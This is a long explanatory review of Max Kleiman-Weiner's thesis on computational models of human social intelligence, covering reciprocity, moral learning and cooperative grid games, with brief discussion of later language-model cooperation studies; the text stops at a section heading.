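# Max Kleiman-Weiner's doctoral thesis "Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence"

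## The question, the plan of the thesis and its shared mathematics

Max Kleiman-Weiner's *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence* is a doctoral thesis in cognitive science, submitted to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on May 4, 2018. He builds mathematical models of how people infer intentions, learn moral values, cooperate, share rewards and judge right and wrong. Joshua Tenenbaum, MIT's professor of computational cognitive science, supervised it. The committee also included Drazen Prelec, who studies economic decisions; Rebecca Saxe, a neuroscientist who studies how people understand other minds; and Fiery Cushman, a moral psychologist.

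In 2019 the thesis won a $10,000 Glushko prize for dissertations in cognitive science, one of five awarded that year. According to the Cognitive Science Society's *Glushko Dissertation Prize* page, the prize is for a "coherent program of research", and a collection of papers can qualify if the author explains how the parts serve one agenda. That condition applies to this thesis, because its six research chapters began as separate papers with changing co-authors. The chapters share one question and a small set of mathematical tools.

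### Learning so much from so little

People almost never face the same social situation twice. Kleiman-Weiner's examples are a first day at elementary school and a dinner that is part of a job interview. In each, a person has to tell friend from foe, guess what others want, protect their reputation and decide who deserves praise or blame, all with very little relevant experience. Kleiman-Weiner asks how people manage this.

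The puzzle is harder for morality. Kleiman-Weiner takes from Hume the point that the senses can't detect virtue or evil, so nothing a child sees or hears marks an act as right or wrong. If the evidence is that limited, the mind must supply the rest. He proposes that people carry mental models of other agents, including their beliefs, desires and intentions, and that those modelled agents have models of other people in turn. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the basic ability to explain and predict what others do by attributing such mental states to them.

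Two fields had already worked on the problem, and he finds each of them half-equipped. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has the precision. Its standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, which the thesis gives with these payoffs (yours first, the other player's second):

| | Other cooperates | Other competes |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 7, 7 | −1, 8 |
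| **You compete** | 8, −1 | 4, 4 |

Whatever the other player does, you gain by competing: 8 beats 7, and 4 beats −1. The other player faces the same sums. So two players who each reason this way end up with 4 apiece when they could have had 7. (Most of the literature calls the selfish move "defecting".)

When the game is repeated, a player can reward or punish what the other did earlier. The best-known strategy, Tit-for-Tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's famous contest between strategies, and it is easy to see trust, punishment and forgiveness in it.

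Kleiman-Weiner thinks we put most of that there ourselves. Tit-for-Tat is a rule for picking a row in one table. If the payoffs change, a third player joins or the moves lose their labels, the rule is no use. Evolving to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma does not teach an agent to be generous when it alone divides a sum of money, or to trust others to contribute to a common pot. Learning by trial and error does not solve this problem either, because it needs long practice at each new task and people don't. He grants that simple models of this kind have taught us a great deal about why reciprocity is beneficial, but he thinks they apply too narrowly.

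Psychology has the opposite problem. Psychologists have described abilities that do seem general enough: theory of mind, "joint intentions" (the sense in which two people carrying a table intend to do it together) and a "moral grammar" (rules of moral judgement that work somewhat like the rules of a language). But these theories are stated in words, so two readers can draw different predictions from the same theory, and often nobody can draw an exact one.

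Kleiman-Weiner's proposed remedy is reverse-engineering. He takes the abilities that psychologists describe and specifies them precisely enough to build into a machine, then compares the machine's choices and judgements with people's. This is a demanding test, because a vague theory can't be turned into a working program. But a working model shows only that a mechanism would be enough to produce the behaviour, and the brain might use a different one. Kleiman-Weiner acknowledges this limit in places, such as the chapter on moral judgement, where he declines to say whether his computations match the steps a person deliberately goes through.

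### The shared tools

The kit has four main pieces, and a lunch break is enough to introduce most of them.

A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much an agent wants it. Mira leaves her office to eat, and there is a soup stall next door and a noodle stall some way off. Her favourite dish adds 5 to her utility, the other dish adds 2, and the walk to the noodle stall subtracts 2. If she prefers noodles, the noodle stall has utility 5 − 2 = 3 and the soup stall has utility 2. If she prefers soup, the noodle stall has utility 2 − 2 = 0 and the soup stall has utility 5.

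A perfectly consistent Mira would always take the higher number. Real people slip, or have reasons the model leaves out, so the thesis uses softmax choice, which it calls the Luce choice rule:

P(action) = exp(β × utility of the action) ÷ the sum of exp(β × utility) over all available actions

The number β (beta) sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best option wins nearly every time. Its size means little apart from the units of utility. Kleiman-Weiner uses β = 5 in his evolutionary simulations and β = 0.003 in a chapter where the stakes run to hundreds of dollars. With β = 1, Mira's chances look like this:

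| | Utility of noodles | Utility of soup | Chance she walks to the noodles |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prefers noodles** | 3 | 2 | 73% |
| **Prefers soup** | 0 | 5 | 0.7% |

A colleague who doesn't know Mira's taste, and starts out at fifty-fifty, sees her walk to the noodle stall. Bayes' rule updates the colleague's belief in each explanation by multiplying the earlier belief by the chance of the observed action under that explanation, then rescaling so that the results sum to one. The colleague's belief that she prefers noodles becomes 0.731 ÷ (0.731 + 0.007), or about 99%. This working back from an observed action to the goals and beliefs that would make it a sensible choice is called inverse planning.

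If she had gone next door for soup, the colleague would have been only 79% sure that she prefers soup, because someone who prefers noodles but doesn't want to walk might do the same. The colleague's inference depends on how much effort an action takes and on how reliable the colleague assumes she is. If β were 0.2, her walk to the noodles would raise the colleague's belief that she prefers noodles to only 67%.

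Inferring a preference helps when the situation changes. Suppose the noodle stall moves, and the walk now subtracts 4 from the value of going there. Someone who had only noted that Mira goes to the noodle stall would expect her there again. The colleague who inferred her preference works out that noodles are now worth 1 to her and soup 2, and puts the chance of noodles at about 27%. The colleague has made a sensible forecast from one observation, for a layout nobody has seen before. This ability, which Tit-for-Tat lacks, illustrates the thesis's answer to its question.

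The example also shows a weakness of inverse planning. Bayes' rule divides belief only among the explanations on the list, so if Mira walked over to meet a friend and the list leaves that out, the colleague is still 99% sure of something the walk gave no evidence for. The observer's conclusions therefore depend heavily on which goals and strategies the modeller includes, and one chapter of the thesis tries to make the list infinite for strategies in repeated games. Several of the models are also hierarchical, meaning that the learner draws conclusions at two levels at once, such as one person's values and what is typical of that person's group. A few observations of one member then help the learner infer the values of the next.

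The fourth tool makes the mathematics social. A welfare weight is how much one agent counts another's welfare in its own utility function:

utility to me = my own welfare + (weight × your welfare)

If I can give up 1 so that you gain 3, helping is worth −1 + 3 × weight to me and doing nothing is worth 0, so helping is better when the weight is above one third. With β = 1, an agent with weight 0 helps 27% of the time and an agent with weight 1 helps 88% of the time. An onlooker who initially considers these two types equally likely becomes 77% confident that the weight is 1 after seeing the agent help once, or 86% confident that it is 0 after seeing the agent refuse once.

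Some form of this weight appears in nearly every chapter. It can be fixed, depend on a belief about the other agent (as for the reciprocal agent in the evolutionary chapter), follow from moral principles a child has learned, or favour one colleague over another when bonuses are due.

Adding weights to the prisoner's dilemma shows why caring about others is not enough. If both players have a weight of 1, each values the other's points as much as their own. Mutual cooperation is then worth 14 to each player, mutual competition 8, and a mismatch 7, so neither gains by exploiting a cooperator. But a player who expects the other to compete still does slightly better by competing, 8 against 7. Two generous players can therefore get stuck competing if each misjudges what the other is about to do. They need to read each other's intentions as well as care about each other, and the thesis is about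 how these two abilities work together.

### Three time-scales, six chapters

Kleiman-Weiner arranges the work by how long each process takes. On the scale of evolution, he asks how minds equipped for cooperation could arise and survive among selfish ones. On the scale of development, he asks how children pick up a moral outlook quickly, and how such outlooks shift over generations. The remaining four chapters cover how people plan, share and judge in the moment.

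He also lists the paper behind each chapter:

| Chapter | Question | Kind of evidence | Source paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | How can cooperation evolve when no two interactions are alike? | Simulated populations | *The Evolution of Cooperation in Cognitively Flexible Agents*, with Vientós, Rand and Tenenbaum (under submission in 2018) |
| 3 | How do people learn whose welfare counts, and how much? | Simulated learners and generations | *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, with Saxe and Tenenbaum (*Cognition*, 2017) |
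| 4 | How do people turn an intention to cooperate or compete into actual moves? | Pairs of people playing grid games online; judgements of players' intentions | *Coordinate to cooperate or compete*, with Ho, Austerweil, Littman and Tenenbaum (Cognitive Science Society conference, 2016) |
| 5 | How can an observer infer a player's strategy from a short record of moves? | Existing data on people playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma; simulated players | *Non-parametric Bayesian inference of strategies in infinitely repeated games*, with Tenenbaum and Zhou (*Econometrics Journal*, 2018) |
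| 6 | Why do people waste resources to avoid looking biased? | People dividing hypothetical bonuses and judging others who did | *Constructing Social Preferences From Anticipated Judgments*, with Shaw and Tenenbaum (Cognitive Science Society conference, 2017) |
| 7 | How do people infer what someone intended, and how does that shape moral judgement? | People judging variants of the trolley problem | *Inference of intention and permissibility in moral decision making*, with Gerstenberg, Levine and Tenenbaum (Cognitive Science Society conference, 2015) |

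The chapters are ordered by argument rather than by date, starting with the paper still awaiting publication and ending with the oldest. The work on moral judgement was already in print three years before the evolutionary model, though a reader who takes the chapters in sequence could easily suppose that it grew out of that model.

Kleiman-Weiner says in the abstract that his framework predicts human behaviour in large experiments, and chapters 4 to 7 compare models with human data. The results in chapters 2 and 3 come only from simulated agents, so they show what could happen under the stated assumptions. Two of the three time-scales, evolution and development, therefore rest on simulation alone. For the third, only chapters 4 and 5 study people playing for real stakes, while chapters 6 and 7 rely on answers to imagined cases.

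### Building machines that cooperate

From the first page, Kleiman-Weiner asks whether the principles found by reverse-engineering could also produce machines that understand people, learn from them and cooperate with them. In the introduction he asks whether machines might learn human values as young children do. He also suggests that a model of moral judgement could give autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars, a way to assess responsibility for their own actions and those of others.

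Kleiman-Weiner wrote that the best artificial intelligence of the day often fell short of a kindergartner's social skills, and he repeats the comparison in his *Précis for "Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence"*, a short summary of the thesis. He made this judgement in 2018, more than four years before the release of ChatGPT, so it is not about current systems.

The concluding chapter 8 explains what Kleiman-Weiner thought was missing from AI. Its famous victories up to then had come in backgammon, chess, Go and poker. In the two-player form of these games, one side's gain is the other's loss, and the best play is well defined. Outside such contests there is no single solution, and the players have to settle what they are trying to achieve as well as how to achieve it, often while making up the rules. His example is Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose one rule is that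 you invent the rules as you go, and he sees office politics and ordinary politeness in much the same way.

Kleiman-Weiner argues that human social thinking differs in kind from machine intelligence because people represent others as agents with minds. Many researchers expected instead that faster hardware and more data would close the gap. His example is a shopping site that recommends a book because other customers bought it. The site needs enormous records to find the correlation, while a person who understands why a friend liked one book can often suggest another.

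The six chapters support this claim only indirectly. They show that models built to represent other minds can do a lot with little data, and that they often outperform simpler alternatives (fixed strategies, stripped-down versions of the same models and a statistical model based on surface cues). The claim is about large networks trained on a great deal of human behaviour. The thesis does not compare its models with such a network, or test whether one could come to represent other minds without being designed to.

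Chapter 8 also describes work that remains to be done. The models deal mostly with agents and very little with physical objects, and Kleiman-Weiner calls combining the two a fundamental challenge. He also leaves language aside, though he expects it to build on the same representations of other people.

Kleiman-Weiner now runs the Computational Minds and Machines lab at the University of Washington. The aims on his website are recognisably those of 2018, with one change in wording. He now asks for moral machines "aligned to our values and autonomy".

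## Simulated populations: how cooperation evolves and moral values are learned

Evolutionary theorists attribute much of the cooperation between unrelated individuals to reciprocity, which can be direct (I help you because you helped me) or indirect (I help you because I saw you help someone else). Tit-for-Tat and similar strategies are specific to one table of payoffs, so in chapter 2 Kleiman-Weiner asks whether a more general kind of reciprocity could spread among selfish agents.

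### An agent that helps its own kind

Chapter 2 has three main types of agent, each with its own utility function:

- **Selfish:** utility = my payoff
- **Altruistic:** utility = my payoff + the sum of everyone else's payoffs
- **Reciprocal:** utility = my payoff + the sum, over all other agents, of (my belief that the agent is reciprocal × its payoff)

The reciprocal agent weights your payoff by how strongly it believes that you are reciprocal too. It counts your payoff as much as its own if it is certain that you are, and ignores it if it is certain that you aren't. This definition is circular, since to be reciprocal is to value reciprocal agents, but that isn't a problem in practice because the agent has a list of possible types and infers which one best explains what you did.

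Suppose Ben can pay 1 to give Cara 3, while Ana watches. Ana starts out believing that anyone has a 0.5 probability of being reciprocal, 0.25 of being selfish and 0.25 of being altruistic. She assumes that Ben starts with the same beliefs about Cara, and β is 5. Kleiman-Weiner presents cases like this only as bar charts. The figures below are new calculations from his equations, leaving out random errors.

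Helping is worth −1 to a selfish Ben, 2 to an altruistic Ben and −1 + (0.5 × 3) = 0.5 to a reciprocal Ben. Under softmax choice, the selfish Ben helps 0.7% of the time, the altruistic Ben almost always and the reciprocal Ben 92% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives Ana's new beliefs about him:

| What Ana sees Ben do | Reciprocal | Selfish | Altruistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help Cara | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
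| Refuse to help Cara | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| Refuse to help Cara, who had refused to help him | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Help Cara, who had refused to help him | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.91 |

If Ana is reciprocal and later gets the same chance to help Ben, she helps him 99% of the time after seeing him help Cara, and about 5% of the time after seeing him refuse to help without provocation. If he refuses someone who had refused him, her opinion of him improves.

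The result in the last row is less attractive. Ben has been kind to someone who was unkind to him, which a reciprocal agent would rarely do. Ana concludes that Ben is an altruist, nearly stops caring about his payoff, and would help him only about 2% of the time.

### Joint belief

Ana can tell whether Ben's refusal was justified or selfish only if she knows what he thought of Cara. But Ben's opinion of Cara depends on what he thinks Cara thought of him, and so on without end. If every agent kept a model of every other agent's models, the number of models would grow exponentially. Modellers often stop after a few levels, but Kleiman-Weiner reports that the agents' beliefs then become unstable.

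He solves this with joint belief, which is what a set of agents would conclude from only the events they all observed. To work out what Ben believes about Cara, Ana considers what an outsider would conclude from only the events that she and Ben both saw. Events that only Ana saw can't have influenced Ben, and she doesn't know about events that only Ben saw. Ben would use the same shared events to work out what Ana believes, so "what I think you think I think" needs no further model.

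Suppose Cara once refused to help Dev, and Ana saw this but Ben didn't. If Ben now refuses to help Cara, Ana knows that Cara deserved it, but also that Ben couldn't have known that. Ana therefore counts his refusal against him just as she would if Cara had never refused anyone, which seems right. But the method can be unfair. If Ben saw Cara refuse Dev and Ana didn't, Ana mistakes his justified refusal for a selfish one.

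### The tournaments

Kleiman-Weiner first tests the agents on a stream of choices that never repeat, which he calls the dynamic dilemma. A program picks two or three agents and makes one of them the decider. The decider can do nothing, or give up some of its own payoff (occasionally none) to give one of the others a larger benefit. The program draws new payoffs and a new number of options each time, and one choice in a hundred goes wrong at random. In each step of the simulated evolution, a randomly chosen agent in the population of ten copies the type of another, and agents with higher total payoffs are more likely to be copied.

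Selfish agents take over when pairs seldom meet again, but reciprocal agents become the largest group as repeat meetings become more common. If each pair meets only once, selfish agents win when the chance that everyone sees a given interaction is below about one half, and reciprocal agents win above that. The reciprocal agent can use both direct and indirect reciprocity without adjustment, because it treats favours it receives and favours it witnesses as the same kind of evidence.

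The next test is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the game for which theorists designed the older strategies. The population has 100 agents, and cooperating gives the other player three times what the cooperator gives up. Without reciprocal agents, the results match earlier research. If nobody makes mistakes and games are long enough, Tit-for-Tat does best, but it lets unconditional cooperators survive, and defectors return to exploit them. Tit-for-Tat does badly when agents make mistakes, because one mistake can set off a long exchange of retaliation. Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, which keeps its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one, then does best until mistakes become common and defectors take over.

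When Kleiman-Weiner adds the reciprocal agent, it beats all of these strategies in games without noise, and with noise it persists at error rates where defectors had previously won. It doesn't cooperate with agents it has identified as unconditional cooperators, which helps it because they can't multiply and give defectors more agents to exploit.

The conditions favour the reciprocal agent, however. It is given the exact set of types in the population, and it starts with a probability of 0.5 that any stranger is its own type. It also does far more computation than Tit-for-Tat, and the simulation doesn't penalise it for this, although real brains use a lot of energy.

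Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) published an expanded version of the chapter, *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They call the agent the Bayesian Reciprocator. They relax only one of its three advantages, the starting belief, and report that the results hold when they vary it. The agent's list of types still matches the tournament's entrants, and they leave discovering new types to future work.

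The model also still doesn't penalize agents for the computation they do, though the paper gives some idea of how much they might need. An agent has to keep a separate set of beliefs for each group of agents that has watched something together. If all interactions are private, or all are public, the number of groups grows only in proportion to the population. If some are public and some private, it can reach 2 to the power of the number of agents, or 1,024 for a population of ten.

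The 2025 contest is harder in other respects. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues add a rival that dislikes inequality, "extortion" strategies designed to profit at a partner's expense, and every deterministic strategy that bases each move on the previous round. They also test a prisoner's dilemma in which players take turns. The reciprocal agent is the most common type in nearly all the prisoner's dilemma settings they tried. It needs about three interactions per pair in the ever-changing dilemmas, and in nine-round games it survives until nearly 30% of actions go wrong.

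Errors in observation harm cooperation much more than errors in action. When everyone watches every interaction but each pair meets only once, selfish agents win as soon as 7.5% of observations are wrong. This happens because the agents rely on joint belief. Each assumes that the others saw what it saw, so their opinions drift apart without anyone noticing.

The selfish agent in both versions is also short-sighted. It takes the best immediate payoff and never helps in order to be trusted later. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that no agent can fake the reciprocal agent's behaviour without adopting it, which is plausible for the rivals they tested. But they did not test a selfish agent that could plan ahead, which would have good reason to reciprocate while being trusted benefited it and then stop.

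The 2025 paper suggests that these principles could help build cooperative AI and align it with human values. The inference looks more useful for this than the utility function, because a machine with the reciprocal agent's utility function would disregard anyone it believed to be different from itself, including people who are unconditionally kind.

### How a learner decides whom to value

In chapter 3, Kleiman-Weiner turns to values that vary between people and cultures. Hiring your brother is considered corruption in some societies and a duty in others. A child has to infer the local view from limited examples and then apply it to people they have never met.

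The chapter's agents share this utility function:

utility = (1 − γ) × my welfare + γ × the sum, over other people, of (α × that person's welfare)

Here γ (gamma) sets how much the agent cares about others overall, and α (alpha) is the welfare weight for one particular person. Nobody could learn a separate α for everyone they might meet, so the agent works out both values from six weighted principles. The weight on *self* sets γ, and the other five principles are reasons to care about someone: *kin*, *in-group*, *all people*, *direct reciprocity* (the two have a cooperative relationship) and *indirect reciprocity* (both belong to a wider circle of cooperators). The chapter calls the six weights, which add up to one, a moral theory.

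α for a person = φ + the sum of the weights on the principles that cover that person

φ (phi) stands for any personal attachment that the principles don't explain. Take someone who puts 0.2 on self, 0.4 on kin, 0.3 on in-group and 0.1 on all people. With no special attachments, she gives a cousin from her own group an α of 0.8 and an unconnected outsider 0.1.

A learner uses inverse planning to infer other people's weights from their choices, such as giving up some welfare to help another person or deciding which of two people gets a benefit. It can see who is kin and who belongs to which group, but must infer reciprocal relationships. The model is hierarchical, so what the learner finds out about one member of a group helps it infer the other members' weights.

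This matters because the learner sees some agents' choices far more often than others'. In one simulation with 20 agents in two equal groups, 223 of the first 500 choices it saw came from two agents, and 65 came from the ten members of the other group. It quickly learned the values of its kin and its own group but remained quite unsure about those of the other group.

### Loving a saint and loving a sinner

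Knowing what other people value doesn't settle what to value yourself. Kleiman-Weiner proposes two motives for changing one's own weights. The first is external alignment, in which a learner moves its principles towards those of the people it values. It looks for the weights with the highest score on this formula:

score = − the sum, over people, of [α for the person × the sum, over principles, of (my weight − that person's weight)²]

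If the α values stay fixed, the learner's best weights are an average of other people's weights in which each person counts in proportion to α. Suppose a child's caregiver puts a weight of 0.1 on all people and a moral hero puts 0.7 on them. A child who is equally attached to both, and to nobody else, ends up with a weight of 0.4. If the attachment to the hero is ten times stronger, the child ends up with about 0.65. The new weights may lead the child to value more people, whose weights then enter the average too.

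An average always lies between the values that go into it. External alignment can therefore spread a moral outlook, but it can't produce one more generous than anybody already holds. For that, the chapter has internal alignment, in which a learner revises its principles to fit its feelings for particular people:

score = − the sum, over people, of [α for the person − the sum of my new weights on the principles that cover that person]²

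Here α includes the attachment φ, so a learner who loves someone its principles neglect has to reconcile that attachment with its principles. Kleiman-Weiner's example is Huckleberry Finn, whose friendship with Jim, a man escaping slavery, conflicts with the racial values Huck grew up with.

Someone who loves a saint can copy the saint's values, which is external alignment. The chapter uses "sinner" to mean someone who is outside the circle of cooperators and has no values worth copying. Of the principles that concern other people, only *all people* covers the sinner, so the learner can value this one person more only by caring more about everyone.

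People can also resolve such a conflict in other ways. Kleiman-Weiner imagines a father with homophobic views who learns that his child is gay. The father could revise his principles, make an exception for his child, or love the child less. The simulations include only the revision of principles.

### Moral change over generations, and the "moral ratchet"

The chapter then follows the 20-agent society over several generations, each learning from the one before. The society starts out parochial, and its members place most of the weight on kin and in-group. In every generation, some learners become attached to one agent besides their caregiver.

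If a quarter of agents form new attachments at random, impartial principles dominate after only three generations. At 15% the shift still happens but takes many generations, and at 5% there is little change. About half of these random attachments link agents from different groups. When agents instead form attachments in proportion to how often they meet, most attachments stay within the group, and even at 25% impartial values take about ten generations to catch up with parochial ones. Without internal alignment, values barely change at any of these rates.

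Kleiman-Weiner then starts the society with impartial values, which stay impartial even when agents form attachments only within their own groups. He calls this a "moral ratchet" because moral circles can widen but don't shrink again when agents form new attachments within their groups.

Another simulation in the same chapter makes a single impartial learner hate someone, represented by a φ of −1. If the learner hates a member of its own group, its concern shrinks to kin and direct reciprocity. If it hates a cooperative outsider, its concern shifts towards the in-group and away from people in general. Although the internal alignment formula works equally well for hatred, the generational simulations include only positive attachments. They show that affection within the group does not undo impartial values, but they don't test what would happen in a society where hatred spreads.

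The chapter's explanation of the ratchet also fits poorly with its formula. Kleiman-Weiner says that no conflict arises, because an impartial agent already values the members of its group. But φ is added to whatever value the principles already assign, so a new friend creates as large a gap for an impartial learner as for a parochial one. Something else must be helping to keep the values stable, perhaps external alignment in a society where everyone is already impartial.

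Kleiman-Weiner does not test this model against human data. He sets the attachments by hand, so the "three generations" result describes the simulation and is not a forecast for any real society.

### Machines that learn values, and the demagogue problem

Near the end of the chapter, Kleiman-Weiner suggests building machines that learn values in this way. They would start with a broad set of abstract principles and learn how to weigh them, partly from the values of the people around them. A machine with too little built in would learn slowly and cope badly with strangers, while one with too much might be unable to represent the moral views people actually hold. He adds that such a machine could learn faster by asking people about difficult cases.

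Kleiman-Weiner says the proposal fits well with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016. In that framework, a human and a robot play a game in which both succeed by the human's standard, but only the human knows it, so the robot has a reason to watch the human and learn. But the robot learns what a person wants in order to help, while the learner in chapter 3 takes on other people's values as its own and must choose whose values to adopt.

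An obvious objection is that the learner will copy a demagogue as readily as a saint. The external alignment formula weights a value only by how much the learner values the person who holds it, and has no term for whether the value is good. If a demagogue replaced the saint in the simulation, the demagogue's values would spread in the same way.

Kleiman-Weiner accepts this, writing that a charismatic dictator or demagogue can lead people to favour their own group at the expense of broader principles. He calls moral learning a double-edged sword, but the chapter offers no safeguard. Through internal alignment, people's attachments to outsiders would weaken a demagogue's influence, but hatred of outsiders would strengthen it. The designer of a moral machine would still have to decide whose values it should learn, which is a large part of the original problem.

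### The same questions with language models

He later co-authored two studies that return to the questions of these chapters using simulations with large language models. The first, *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), tests cooperation in GovSim, a simulation in which five AI agents share a resource for up to twelve months. In one scenario, the resource is a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and discuss it, and then the remaining stock doubles. If the lake is full, they can take 10 tons each and the stock will return to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers.

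Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models, and most of them used up the resource within two months. The best, GPT-4o, lasted the full year in 53% of runs. When the agents couldn't talk, overuse rose by 22%. These results come from the models of early 2024, so they are weak evidence about the much stronger ones in use now. Researchers still use the testbed. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), for example, studies self-government in a GovSim commons.

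The agents in GovSim are language models following written instructions. They have no reciprocal utility function and do no explicit Bayesian inference about one another, so GovSim doesn't use the thesis's models, though Piatti and colleagues cite the papers behind three of the thesis's chapters as background. One result is still relevant to chapter 2. Models that were better at working out how much they could safely catch, given their beliefs about the other agents, also made the resource last longer. But how long it lasted correlated even more strongly with a simpler skill, choosing a sustainable amount when acting alone, so the better models may just have been more capable in general.

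The paper also tests universalization, the idea from moral psychology of asking "what if everybody did that?" The researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. This lengthened survival by about four months on average. But the sentence also told the agents the safe amount, which many of the models had difficulty calculating, so the gain may be due as much to being given this number as to moral reasoning.

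The second simulation is closer to chapter 3 because it concerns how beliefs and values spread and become fixed. The learner in that chapter observes agents whose values are already settled and who don't learn from it. A popular chatbot, however, learns from people who are also learning from it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies this loop with its own mathematical model. The model draws on earlier work about chains of learners and about people following the crowd, and does not use external or internal alignment.

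In their model, many users and one AI system try to estimate the same unknown number. Each user makes private measurements and also consults the AI, whose answer is built partly from the users' earlier opinions. The users take that answer for independent evidence, and so count their own views twice. For N participants, the group is certain to settle on a false answer if

(N − 1) × the AI's trust in users × the users' trust in the AI > 1

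With 100 users, this happens once both levels of trust are above 0.1, where 1 means trusting the other's opinion as much as one's own.

Qiu and colleagues then had 100 language-model agents discuss four controversial topics with a shared adviser that summarised the agents' opinions back to them. On every topic, the group converged on a view near one extreme. Evidence from real users is weaker. In a large collection of ChatGPT conversations, the range of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages narrowed over time for GPT-4 but widened for GPT-3.5-turbo. Diversity tended to fall faster after model updates, as the hypothesis predicts, but the researchers call this early-stage evidence and are not yet certain why it happened.

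## People playing games: joint intentions and the inference of strategies

Kleiman-Weiner begins chapter 4 by setting aside payoff tables, in which a player cooperates by picking a row. In real life, someone who has decided to cooperate still has to work out how, step by step, and other people see only the steps. He wanted games with both difficulties, and took the rules from earlier computer science work by Enrique Munoz de Cote and Michael Littman.

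### The grid games

Two players each control a coloured circle on a small grid. On each turn, they simultaneously choose whether to stay put or try to move to a neighbouring square. Staying put has no penalty, but a player who tries to move loses 1 point, even if the move fails. The players can't share a square or swap places, and if both try to enter the same square, a random draw decides who gets in. The round ends when a player reaches a goal of their own colour, which earns them 10 points, so both can score only if they arrive on the same turn.

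No single move in these games means "cooperate". In one game, which resembles the prisoner's dilemma, both players score if they go to the sides. Going to the middle takes fewer moves, but if both players head there, they collide and only one gets the reward. A player who steps towards the middle may be about to grab the goal or to wait, and the other player has to guess which.

### One planner for two players

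The model gives each player two ways to plan. In cooperative mode, the player imagines a group agent, a single planner that controls both circles and tries to maximise their combined utility:

group utility = w × player 1's points + (1 − w) × player 2's points

If w is 0.5, both players count equally. The group agent evaluates each pair of moves, counting the points it can expect later, and picks a pair by softmax choice. It plans for every position the players might reach, including those after a collision. Each player then carries out its own half of the plan. No actual planner directs the players, but their halves fit together if both imagine the same one. Neither has to reason about what the other thinks it is thinking, much as joint belief let the agents in chapter 2 avoid that regress.

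In competitive mode, a player predicts that its opponent will take the best route to its own goal, as if alone on the grid, and makes the best response to that prediction. A player could instead assume that the opponent is making the same sort of prediction, and so on to higher levels, but Kleiman-Weiner reports that extra levels made little difference.

The player uses Bayes' rule to choose between the two modes. It compares how likely the other player's moves were under each one, then cooperates with someone who seems to be cooperating and competes with someone who doesn't. This is Tit-for-Tat applied to intentions instead of moves. In a social dilemma, where each player is tempted to take advantage of the other, a joint success is good evidence that both meant to cooperate. It is weaker evidence in a coordination game, where the players' interests hardly conflict and two competitive players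 might both reach their goals by luck.

Two players who have decided to cooperate can still get in each other's way. In one game, one player has to go around the other. The player who makes the detour earns 7 points and the one who waits earns 9. With w at 0.5, the group agent values both arrangements at 8 and has no preference about who goes around, so both players may wait or both may set off.

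A small change in w makes one plan worth more than the other. At w = 0.6, ignoring the model's discount on later rewards, the plan in which player 2 goes around is worth (0.6 × 9) + (0.4 × 7) = 8.2, and the reverse is worth 7.8. Players start with w at 0.5 and re-estimate it after each round from what the pair just did. If player 1 went around, the estimate shifts in player 2's favour and player 1 becomes more likely to go around again, so a player who holds out for the 9 points tends to keep getting them. Kleiman-Weiner acknowledges that this can make cooperation more reliable but less fair. It also discourages taking turns, the obvious fair solution.

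In another game, the players must circle in the same direction, and clockwise and anticlockwise are equally good for both, so w can't break the tie. If each chose at random, they would clash half the time. The model therefore adds a bonus to pairs of moves that have worked before. This bonus is specific to one grid, whereas w is an input to planning and so carries over to new grids.

### Thirty rounds with a stranger

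Kleiman-Weiner and his co-authors recruited people online, matched them at random and had each pair play one game for 30 rounds, without telling them how many rounds there would be. Bonuses depended on points. About 50 pairs played each of four games. The researchers counted a round as cooperative if both players reached a goal, then correlated each pair's rate of cooperation with the rate that the model predicted. They did the same for two lesioned models, each with only one of the planning modes:

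| Game | Full model | Competitive mode only | Cooperative mode only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A (coordination)** | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| **B (coordination)** | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| **C (social dilemma)** | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| **D (social dilemma)** | 0.97 | −0.09 | −0.03 |

The high correlations in the first column are less impressive than they look, because the model predicts each round from everything the pair has done so far. A rule that predicted a repeat of the pair's last result would get every pair's overall rate right to within one round in 30, since its predictions would be an opening guess followed by the pair's first 29 results. Its correlation would be close to 1. Kleiman-Weiner does not compare his model with this rule.

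The comparison with the lesioned models is more informative because it shows which parts of the theory are necessary. In game B, a model that always plans cooperatively nearly explains the results. In the social dilemmas, especially game D, neither planning mode alone comes close to explaining the results, and the model has to be able to switch between them.

The experiment also doesn't support one of the thesis's broader claims. Kleiman-Weiner writes in the introduction and the précis that people reciprocate "even when the game changes after each interaction". That would be strong evidence for his view that people respond to intentions rather than to particular moves. But in the chapter 4 experiment, each pair played the same game 30 times. He says he had room for only some of his results, and describes the transfer of cooperation to new games as work in progress.

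A separate study tested the inference of intentions more directly by having people watch two players make a few moves and rate how cooperative each was. In the game that resembles the prisoner's dilemma, observers inferred a joint intention to cooperate after both players took just one step towards the sides. If the blue player stepped towards the middle, they rated blue as slightly competitive. They changed their minds if blue then waited, and became surer if blue went straight for the goal. After a collision in the middle, both players looked competitive, but blue could repair its reputation by waiting, while yellow's stayed low.

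The model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.9. This is better evidence than the 30-round results because the model used only the players' moves and could not copy earlier ratings. Its clearest error was in a game based on a four-way road junction, where one player has to let the other pass. It rated players who collided as more cooperative than people did.

### Is this a joint intention?

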